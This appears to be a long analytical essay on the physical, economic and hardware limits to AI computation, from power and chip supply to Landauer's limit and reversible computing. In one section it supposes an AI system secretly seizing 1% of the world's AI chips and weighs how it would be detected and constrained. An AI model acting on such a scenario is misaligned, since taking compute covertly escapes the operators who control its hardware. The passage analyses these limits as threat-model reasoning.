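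T × B / D seconds.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP uses 58 trillion tokens. With batches of 100 million tokens and a deadline of 100 days, the chips have about 15 seconds for each update, which is more than enough time. Under the same conditions, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP leaves them about one second to pass the data forward and backward through every layer of the network and share updates for some 40 trillion parameters, or about 80 terabytes at two bytes each.

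Larger batches would allow more time for each update, but beyond a certain size they stop making each update more useful. Networks can also send more data at once. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train independently and combine their results only once every few hundred updates. This makes it easier to spread a run over distant sites, though it may reduce efficiency somewhat. This limit doesn't seem to constrain training yet, and because much of the remedy is software, it could be eased faster than a new factory could be built.

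### Money

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that data centres cost about $29 billion per gigawatt, including the chips. At that price, the 99 sites it tracks would cost nearly $600 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI projected that the largest technology companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations around the same time. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, so they would depend more on what investors think.

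Investors became nervous in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

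A fall in share prices doesn't reduce the cash a company already has, but it makes raising more money more expensive. So far orders have held up. On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Finance isn't yet limiting total computation, though it may already be limiting weaker borrowers. It could become a limit within months if lenders lose confidence, and it could ease just as fast. A long slump would do more lasting damage, because chip and memory makers would cancel factories that buyers will want in 2029.

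### A large buyer in a fixed market

In the short run, an agent with enough money can get more computation, as the brute-force reply assumes, but the world's total supply is fixed. Suppose 100 units of compute are for sale this year and no more can be produced at any price. If one buyer spends b and the others together spend B, the price per unit settles at (b + B)/100, and the buyer gets a share b/(b + B) of the total.

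| The buyer spends | The others spend | Price per unit | The buyer gets | The others get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion | 10 units | 90 units |
| $30 billion | $90 billion | $1.2 billion | 25 units | 75 units |
| $100 billion | $90 billion | $1.9 billion | 53 units | 47 units |
| $810 billion | $90 billion | $9 billion | 90 units | 10 units |

Tripling the budget brings 2.5 times as much compute, and all of the increase comes from other buyers. Going from 10 units to 90 takes 81 times the money. Real markets are more complicated, since rivals may raise their own budgets or hold long contracts that later bidders can't break. The phone buyers in IDC's forecast are in the last column, and many of them will go without.

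A buyer in this market can still gain a lead over rivals by spending more. In the second row, the buyer's compute relative to everyone else's rises from one-ninth to one-third, exactly in line with its spending. A fixed supply therefore prevents a sudden jump in total computation but doesn't stop a richer buyer from pulling ahead of its competitors. Over several years, high prices also pay for new factories, which increase the total.

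### The forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a study of how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. The compute used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI estimated how far each of four limits would let that growth continue.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (central estimate) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
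| Chip manufacturing | 9 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

Power was the tightest constraint, and the forecast based on it was that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 10,000 times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

The available hardware has kept pace with the forecast. If Colossus 2 worked on a single training run for 100 days at 30% of its peak, it could do about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, whereas growth of fourfold a year from GPT-4 would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by now. Two sites have already passed one gigawatt, the low end of the 1 to 5 gigawatts forecast for single sites by 2030. It is less clear whether anyone has trained a model on this scale, since the leading companies no longer publish their training compute and four of them share Colossus 2.

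Performing 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days would take about 26 times the computing power of Colossus 2. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate a site would be large enough in the second half of 2029. That rate may not last. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, it would have about three times the computing power of Colossus 2, whereas the trend would give six times. A site 26 times as powerful as Colossus 2 in late 2029 would need about 12 gigawatts and cost roughly $450 billion at present prices. Linking several sites looks more likely than building one that large, and the forecast allowed for that.

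So far, though, chips have been scarcer than power. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Epoch AI, December 2025) explains why power might matter less. American electricity supply grew slowly for decades mainly because demand did, so its past growth is a poor guide to how fast it could grow. Companies can add gas turbines and solar panels, or get connected sooner by agreeing to use less power during the few hours when the grid is most strained. They can also afford to pay more for power. A gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $530 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, while the data centre that uses it costs $5.8 billion a year if its owner spreads its $29 billion cost over five years. Doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 8%.

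That argument is convincing about cost but less so about time. Turbine makers have long backlogs of orders, and neighbours and local governments can block a site no matter how much the company offers to pay.

### Whether the hardware is nearly exhausted

All of these projections assume that chips keep improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let models run on shorter numbers, argued that they mostly won't. Computation requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic on it, and he argued that moving data is now the main constraint. Smaller transistors improve arithmetic much more than memory. In his account, graphics chips stopped making real gains in performance per dollar around 2018. Later progress came from features that designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying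 grids of numbers, faster memory, and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expected improvements in how chips are connected within a rack to run out soon too. Because each equal step in AI performance needs exponentially more resources, he estimated that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the AI company Together AI, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He agreed that computation is physical and finite but argued that developers were far from using what they had. Recent training runs reached only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and chips often ran at less than a tenth of peak speed when models answered questions. Developers had also trained existing models on older chips and in smaller clusters than those then being built.

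DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, bears this out. Its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.8 million chip-hours, so the chips averaged 17% of their peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, and Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 700 times as many.

The record on chips partly supports Dettmers. Between 2016 and 2022, Nvidia's leading chip became about 100 times faster and gave 17 times as much computation per dollar. Those figures appear to compare 16-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the new one, so a factor of two comes from shorter numbers alone. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shorten them further. But it finds that the latest chips have kept to the long-run trend in performance per dollar, and that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Dettmers expected gains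 from memory and connections between chips to run out, but both were still improving.

Fu's reserves are also finite. Going from 20% of peak to 40% doubles the useful work, but only once, and nobody can exceed 100%. Larger clusters cost more, whatever the quality of their chips.

Money matters more to the growth of the stock than either of them suggests. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 1.3-fold a year, so a 2.5-fold rise in new capacity needs spending to grow about 1.9-fold. On a log scale, spending supplies 70% of the growth. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, capacity could still grow 1.9-fold a year for as long as investors kept nearly doubling their outlay. They can't do that for many years, and a stall in hardware would make the slowdown sharper when it came. (Physics sets limits of its own, but they lie well beyond these.)

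### An AI system without machines of its own

People and their institutions own all the machines counted here. A firm can sign leases, borrow against its chips and take a supplier to court. A state can also raise taxes, build power stations and stop exports, as the United States has done with advanced chips for China. An AI system cannot do any of this in its own right, and it runs on hardware that its operator provides and can switch off.

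OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company doesn't need to own the computers it uses, but they have contracts that a cloud company must honour. An AI system would need a person or firm to sign for it. It can still come to direct a great deal of computation with its operator's permission. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, and an agent that chooses which experiments to run is already deciding how to use its operator's computing power.

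An AI system that secretly took over 1% of the world's running AI chips would have about 370,000 H100e, only a quarter of Colossus 2. These scattered machines could run many separate copies of the system but would be poor for training a large model, which needs fast connections. The owners would also have reason to look for the intruder, because in a shortage paying customers would want the stolen chip time. Smugglers have moved a comparable amount of hardware into China, about 660,000 H100e by Epoch AI's central estimate, but they had willing buyers and several years. To expand beyond what it could steal, the AI system would have to wait for memory and chips like every other buyer, and find people to build the data centre.

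## Physical limits on computation per joule and per kilogram

Physics limits how much computation can be done with a joule of energy or a kilogram of matter, even for a company that owned every chip factory and power station. Today's machines are at least millions of times short of those limits, but chips of the present kind will probably stop improving long before they reach them.

### The heat from erasing a bit

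In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat. T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, or 27°C, this *Landauer limit* is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit exists because the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. Resetting a bit to 0 removes the record of whether it was 0 or 1. As Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, that information must go either into another part of the computer or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Ordinary arithmetic constantly loses information too. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), the answer 4 doesn't show whether the computer added 2 and 2 or 1 and 3.

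The formula assumes that the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. A machine can approach the limit only by working very slowly. Moving or flipping a bit has no such minimum, because neither loses information.

Cooling a computer doesn't reduce the minimum total energy it needs. The limit is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvins than at 300. But even an ideal refrigerator releases 75 joules into a 300-kelvin room for every joule it removes at 4 kelvins, which cancels the gain exactly. Real refrigerators release even more. In *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, Amir (2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches at an estimated five times the limit. It operates at about 4 kelvins, so cooling takes away much of its claimed millionfold advantage over today's chips.

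### From erased bits to operations per joule

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) converts Landauer's limit into FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). At 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, one joule allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two and produces one, so it erases about eight bits. Allowing a little more for intermediate steps brings the total to about ten bits per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Real multiplying circuits create and discard many intermediate values, so ten is a low figure and the resulting limit is generous.

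The table shows what two Nvidia chips can do at their peak speed and rated power. The B200 is the successor to the H100.

| Chip | 16-bit FLOP/J | 8-bit FLOP/J | 4-bit FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (700 watts) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | no 4-bit mode |
| B200 (1,000 watts) | 2.3 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^12 |

Davidson and colleagues estimate that today's chips perform about 10^13 FLOP/J, but the B200 reaches that only in 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, which their limit assumes, the B200 is below the limit by a factor of about 7 million and the H100 by about 11 million. The gap is wider in practice because chips run well below their peak speed and the memory and networking around them also use power.

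### How far present chips can go

Chips of the present kind can't get anywhere near Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated for Epoch AI where they will stop. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all chips.) They added the two largest energy costs of an operation:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

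They gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches for a 4-bit operation, and drew random values from these ranges thousands of times. The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times the circuitry of a 4-bit one, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves.

That factor of about 200 is uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000. Starting from the B200, which has already achieved part of that gain, the estimate leaves a further improvement of about 130-fold at 16 bits and more than 500-fold at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure is higher because halving the length of the numbers only doubles the speed of real chips, while it should shrink the multiplication circuitry fourfold.

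The efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 207-fold gain would take 21 years from 2023. Chip makers are still finding improvements. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM has stacked transistors vertically in a new chip that is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2021 predecessor and could reach the market within five years.

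Ho and colleagues left optical links, analogue computing, chips that calculate inside their memory, and circuits that recycle their energy out of their estimate. Landauer's limit allows about 25,000 times more computation per joule than they estimated, and only technologies like these could achieve any of that further gain.

### Where the energy goes now

Today's chips use most of their energy on things other than erasing information. The energies below are typical figures that Ho and colleagues collected.

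| Task | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 52 million |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 210 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes over 500 times as much energy as doing one operation with it. Programmers compensate by using each number many times per read. This is easy when a chip processes thousands of pieces of text together, but hard when it serves a single user.

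Sending a bit along a wire takes a lot of energy because the whole wire has to be charged. The energy is proportional to the wire's length and to the square of the voltage. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire has stayed at about two picofarads since at least 2007, although transistors have shrunk enormously. Lowering the voltage would help more. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the energy by a factor of 12. In theory transistors could switch at 0.036 volts, but a transistor that was on would then carry only about four times the current of one that was off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved.

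Preventing errors also takes energy. In a simple model, random thermal motion pushes a bit over an energy barrier E with probability e^(−E/kT). With a barrier at Landauer's limit, kT ln 2, this probability is one half, so the bit stores no information. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, that makes 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. Keeping thermal errors to one a year then requires a barrier of about 61 kT, nearly 90 times Landauer's limit. Ordinary chips turn all of that energy into heat, though physics doesn't require them to.

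Packing components closer together shortens the wires but leaves less surface for heat to escape through. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, so a stack of ten such layers would have to shed 860 watts through each square centimetre. Spreading the machine out makes cooling easier, but signals take longer to cross it because they can't travel faster than light. Light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100. A signal between data centres 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 6 million cycles each way, so a calculation whose steps depend on one another can't use both sites efficiently.

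### Computing without erasing

A computer that erases nothing is not subject to Landauer's limit. This is called *reversible computing*, and it needs different logic gates. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. The reversible Toffoli gate takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. Circuits made of such gates can carry out any computation.

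Leftover bits accumulate, and Landauer thought they would fill the memory and make the idea useless. In 1973 Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, showed that a machine can clear them by running the calculation forward, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backward. This takes twice as long, and the machine needs enough memory to hold the leftover bits until they are cleared. Later methods trade memory against time.

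Present chips waste so much more than kT ln 2 that the nearer prize is the electrical charge they throw away. Charging a circuit of capacitance C suddenly to voltage V wastes ½CV² as heat. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the loss when the voltage rises gradually over a time T instead. It is the same amount multiplied by

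2RC/T,

where R is the resistance and T is much longer than RC. If T is 100 times RC, the circuit wastes only 2% as much. The charge can then flow back into the power supply for the next operation. Engineers call this *adiabatic* logic. Reversible gates matter here because, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains, the charge has no path back to the supply unless the circuit undoes the calculation that put it there.

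Reducing the energy per operation requires running the chip more slowly. At half speed, each operation uses half the energy and the chip does half as many operations a second, so it draws a quarter of the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, described this fourfold saving to FirstPrinciples. Two chips running at half speed do the same work as one at full speed, using half the power.

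Buying a second chip to halve the power isn't worthwhile at present prices. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity for five years at about $3,000, so the second chip would cost $30,000 and save about $1,500. Slow reversible chips will make sense if hardware becomes much cheaper relative to energy, or if a site can't get more power at any price.

### Reversible hardware in 2025 and 2026

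Vaire has built the most advanced working example of reversible computing, a test chip called Ice River. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 Ice River used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank of Vaire, who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

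Other reports give larger savings. Three months earlier, Kahn's *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* (2025) gave a figure of 50% from initial tests. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* lists an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a bank of capacitors. If the factor is the energy a chip would use without recycling divided by the energy it actually uses, these are savings of 29% and 44%. The adder's figure matches the 30%, and it is more useful than the capacitors' because an adder computes something. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had kept the logic simple on its first chip and would concentrate on logic in the second. In April 2026, the analyst Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

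Simulations have shown somewhat larger savings. Łukowski and colleagues modelled adiabatic circuits in a modern 16-nanometre process and found energy savings of up to about fivefold at reduced speeds. Some energy was lost no matter how slowly the voltage rose. For instance, a transistor stops conducting below a certain voltage, so the last of the charge can't return to the supply. Very slow circuits also lose more energy to leakage in each cycle.

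In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a commercial product. He blames the inductor, the component that stores the recycled energy between operations, because ordinary ones waste too much of it. Superconducting inductors could waste less. A single layer of them should be enough for the small, cold chips that control quantum computers, but a chip like the B200 would need hundreds of layers.

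Reversible computing therefore cuts energy use by a factor of about 1.4 in working hardware and 5 in simulation, whereas reaching Landauer's limit would require a factor of several million. No known law of physics stops engineers from going further, but nobody has shown how to build a large reversible processor that does useful work at a competitive cost.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

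The human brain runs on roughly 10 watts, and people disagree about how much more efficient a machine could be. Yudkowsky has cited the brain's thermodynamic inefficiency as a reason to expect AI to far surpass it. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. If so, an AI that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room for hardware gains, and a sudden takeoff would be less likely.

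Cannell's estimate of the power the brain needs has two main parts, the synapses and the wiring. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and Cannell thinks they perform 10^14 to 10^15 simple multiplications a second. Each multiplication is analogue, so its precision depends on how many charged particles take part. Matching 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles at roughly 10^-20 joules each, or 10^-15 joules per multiplication, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain. The wiring is about a billion metres long and carries around ten bits a second. At 10^-19 joules per bit for each nanometre, it needs another watt. The total is within about a factor of ten of the power the brain uses.

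By the same count, the brain does 10^13 to 10^14 operations per joule. That is up to about 20 times as many as a B200 does in 8-bit arithmetic, but five or six orders of magnitude below the 3 × 10^19 that follows from Landauer's limit. Much of the dispute comes from the difference between Landauer's limit and Cannell's minimum, which also includes the energy needed for reliable bits, analogue precision and charging wires.

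Critics objected that physics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and that a machine can recover the energy in a reliable bit instead of wasting it. One critic calculated that a digital multiplier need use no more than about 0.32 electronvolts to multiply two 8-bit numbers, roughly 1/20,000 of Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that this ignored the energy required by errors and wiring, which only reversible or other exotic machines could avoid. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when he meant only that.

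With that qualification, the claim is plausible and fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's estimate for chips. But Cannell takes the brain's operations as given. Evolution may have made each synapse efficient without finding the method of thinking that needs the fewest synaptic operations. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so an algorithm with a million sequential steps was never available to evolution.

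Critics also replied that a less efficient machine can still do more by using more energy. A bird flies further per calorie than an aeroplane, but an aeroplane burns far more fuel and crosses an ocean faster. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized AI on existing chips would need about a kilowatt per copy if a thousand copies shared the hardware. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs under $900 a year, much less than a person's wages. Even if no machine ever beat the brain per joule, an agent with a gigawatt could run a million such copies. This is the strongest reply to Cannell's argument, because it holds even if all of his physics is right.

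### The fastest possible kilogram

The limits so far concern energy that a computer turns into heat. Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can work with the energy it contains, whether or not it uses any up. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least a time

t = πħ/2E

to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. The whole computer can therefore do at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more parts makes each one slower and leaves the total unchanged.

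Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass counts as usable energy, E = mc² is 9 × 10^16 joules and the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. In the early 1960s Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit of mc²/h, where h is 2πħ, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for a kilogram. Lloyd's figure is exactly four times Bremermann's. Critics said Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle, so the later bound is safer to use.

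Memory has a ceiling too. Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold no more than

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. The bound rests on the physics of black holes and assumes that gravity inside the sphere is weak, or at most as strong as a black hole's. For a kilogram within five centimetres of a centre, it gives about 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of matter and radiation in a litre could actually store only about 2 × 10^31. A one-kilogram black hole would reach Bekenstein's bound, but it is so small that this comes to only 4 × 10^16 bits, or about five petabytes.

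Nobody could build the one-kilogram computer, because it would have to convert all its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion, and no known method could contain or control it. Correcting its errors would also release heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. The figure of 5 × 10^50 operations per second is still an upper limit for any computer with a mass of one kilogram.

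A less extreme version leaves the matter intact and stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram could then do about 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would release 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so a computer this fast would have to be almost perfectly reversible. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading 10^23 bits through a single channel at a trillion bits a second takes over 3,000 years.

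### What physics rules out

Trying every key of a cipher is a good test of these limits because the number of steps is known exactly. The table gives the minimum energy a machine at room temperature would use if it erased just one bit for each key, excluding the energy needed to test the keys.

| Key length | Least energy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.0002 joules | a 10-watt bulb for 20 microseconds |
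| 128 bits | 10^18 joules | roughly a year of Britain's electricity |
| 192 bits | 2 × 10^37 joules | the Sun's output for 1,500 years |
| 256 bits | 3 × 10^56 joules | almost 3 trillion times what the Sun emits in its lifetime |

A country could supply the minimum energy that Landauer's limit sets for a 128-bit key search, so the key is protected because machines use far more than that minimum. The Bitcoin miners described earlier use about 1.3 × 10^-11 joules per trial, so at their efficiency 2^128 trials would take 4.6 × 10^27 joules, nearly 5 billion times the minimum. For a 256-bit key, no improvement in ordinary hardware could make the search possible. Cooling the machine to about 3 kelvins, the temperature of deep space, would reduce the energy a hundredfold, but the search would still take tens of billions of times too much.

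The same reasoning applies to any method that takes 2^n steps and erases at least one bit in each. With all the energy the Sun will ever emit, a machine at Landauer's limit could try every subset of about 214 items, compared with 39 for the earlier budget of a trillion steps. (How much of the Sun's energy anyone could use is a separate matter.)

A reversible machine could in principle get past this floor, and the bound on speed wouldn't rule out the search either. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at the Margolus–Levitin limit, could take 2^256 steps in under a minute, but it would have to be a planet-sized version of Lloyd's plasma. For 512-bit keys, the same machine would need about 10^71 years. Quantum computers are reversible while they calculate, and Grover's algorithm would reduce a search for a 256-bit key to about 2^128 steps. At a microsecond per step, one quantum computer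 would take about 9 × 10^24 years. All these figures assume that the attacker has to search for the key, which a flaw in the cipher could make unnecessary.

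## How much energy could go into computation

The limit on an agent's computation depends on how much energy it can get and how much computation each joule allows. To illustrate how much energy intelligence can gain, Gwern wrote that humanity "now controls a large fraction of the biosphere's energy".

Ecologists have estimated that fraction. Plants use part of the energy they catch from sunlight to stay alive and store the rest in new leaves, wood and roots. Ecologists call the stored part *net primary production* and usually count it in tonnes of carbon a year. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, estimated that people appropriated 14.8 billion tonnes in 2005. That was 25% of what the land would grow if nobody farmed or built on it, up from 13% in 1910. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the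 Anthropocene?* (2022) gives 28%, and *How Circular Can the Chemical Industry Sector Be(come)?* cites an estimate of 30%. Older estimates ran from 10% to 55%, according to *How does the earth system generate and maintain thermodynamic disequilibrium* (2011).

"Controls" is too strong a word for part of this quarter of the land's production. Besides crops, timber, grazed grass and plants lost in fires that people start, the 25% includes growth that never happens, because a field usually produces less than the forest it replaced. This lost growth made up about 30% of the total in 2005. The oceans produce nearly as much as the land, and people take little of that, so people's share of the whole biosphere's production is closer to 14%.

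### Why farmland does not power computers

A kilogram of carbon in plant matter holds about 37 megajoules, so 14.8 billion tonnes a year comes to about 17 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts). Published conversions range from 8 TW in *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020) to the 31 TW that goes with the 28% estimate. For comparison, people used 655 exajoules of fuel and other primary energy in 2025, an average of about 21 TW, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026).

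Hardly any of the 17 TW could run a computer. Agriculture accounts for about 85% of it, and human bodies use only about 0.8 TW after losses, according to *Empowering the Earth system by technology* (2020). An agent that wanted this energy for its chips would have to take people's food or clear more land. In a scenario from Krausmann and colleagues, harvesting an extra 250 exajoules of plants a year for energy by 2050 raises the appropriated share to 44%. Power stations that turned a third of the energy in those plants into electricity would deliver under 3 TW, less electricity than the world uses now. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* suggests that people can safely appropriate only about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, just over a third of what they took in 2005.

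Solar panels are a much better source of energy than plants. Land plants store roughly 0.3% of the sunlight that falls on land, whereas an ordinary panel turns about 20% of the sunlight it receives into electricity.

While the appropriated amount doubled, population grew fourfold and economic output 17-fold, so the history of farming is also not simply one of brute force. Higher crop yields explain part of the difference, and so do fossil fuels, which replaced firewood and draft animals.

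### From data centres to the Sun

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the most widely used figures for data centres. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that AI-focused centres are expected to triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts. The figure for all electricity comes from *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (IEA, 2026).

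| Flow of energy | Average power | Multiple of AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 0.018 TW | 1 |
| All data centres, 2025 | 0.055 TW | 3 |
| All electricity, 2025 | 3.3 TW | 180 |
| All human energy use, 2025 | 21 TW | 1,200 |
| All photosynthesis, land and sea | 220 TW | 12,000 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 174,000 TW | 10 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 TW | 2 × 10^16 |

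AI data centres used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their consumption grew by 50% that year, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. People responded by using AI more, and newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

For now, AI can grow without taking electricity from anyone else. World demand rose by about 800 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, and data centres of all kinds accounted for only 70 terawatt-hours of that. The increase was five times the total consumption of AI data centres. If their consumption kept growing by 50% a year and the world's electricity supply stayed constant, they would use 30% of it in about ten years, or in 18 years at the IEA's projected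 growth rate.

Higher levels of energy use are much further off. *Energetics of the brain and AI*, from aleph.se, extrapolates that people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's whole output in 911. Those dates fit the growth of electricity use, which had been doubling every 19 years. Total energy use had been doubling only every 45 years, and at that rate both dates would be roughly twice as far away.

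### The heat the Earth has to lose

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. If people release P watts that would not otherwise have warmed the planet, its temperature rises by roughly

ΔT = P / (A × λ),

where A is the Earth's surface area, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, and λ is the extra radiation from each square metre per degree of warming. With feedbacks such as extra water vapour, λ is about 1.3 watts. The 21 TW that people use now therefore warms the Earth directly by only about 0.03°C, far less than the carbon dioxide from burning fuel does. At 1,000 TW the direct warming would be about 1.5°C. At 10,000 TW the formula gives 15°C, which is too large a change for it to be accurate but is plainly intolerable.

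This limit applies in full to nuclear power, fusion, and energy beamed down from space. Solar power can avoid it if the panels are placed over dark sea, which would have absorbed nearly all the same sunlight anyway. Deserts are less suitable because sand reflects much of the sunlight that panels would absorb. If bare sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and a panel reflects only 5%, the panel absorbs an extra 30% of the sunlight and converts 20% of the sunlight into electricity, so each watt of electricity adds 1.5 watts of heat.

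### Computers in orbit

In orbit, a computer can run on sunlight that would have missed the Earth and radiate its heat into space. Companies have begun to try this on a tiny scale. The Chinese company ADA Space launched 12 computing satellites in May 2025, the first of a planned 2,800. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying a single H100 chip, and used the chip to run and train small language models. Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

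Cooling is harder in a vacuum because no air or water carries the heat away. A surface at 300 kelvins radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a flat radiator with two faces radiates 920 watts for each square metre of panel. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator, or somewhat more to allow for warmth from the Sun and the Earth. Its solar panels would have to be larger still, at nearly three square kilometres if they convert 25% of the sunlight. A large computer in orbit also has to be spread thin to stay cool. By the formula on aleph.se, a solid ball producing 100 kilowatts per cubic metre, roughly the density of a modern AI server rack, could have a radius of only 1.4 centimetres before its surface passed 300 kelvins.

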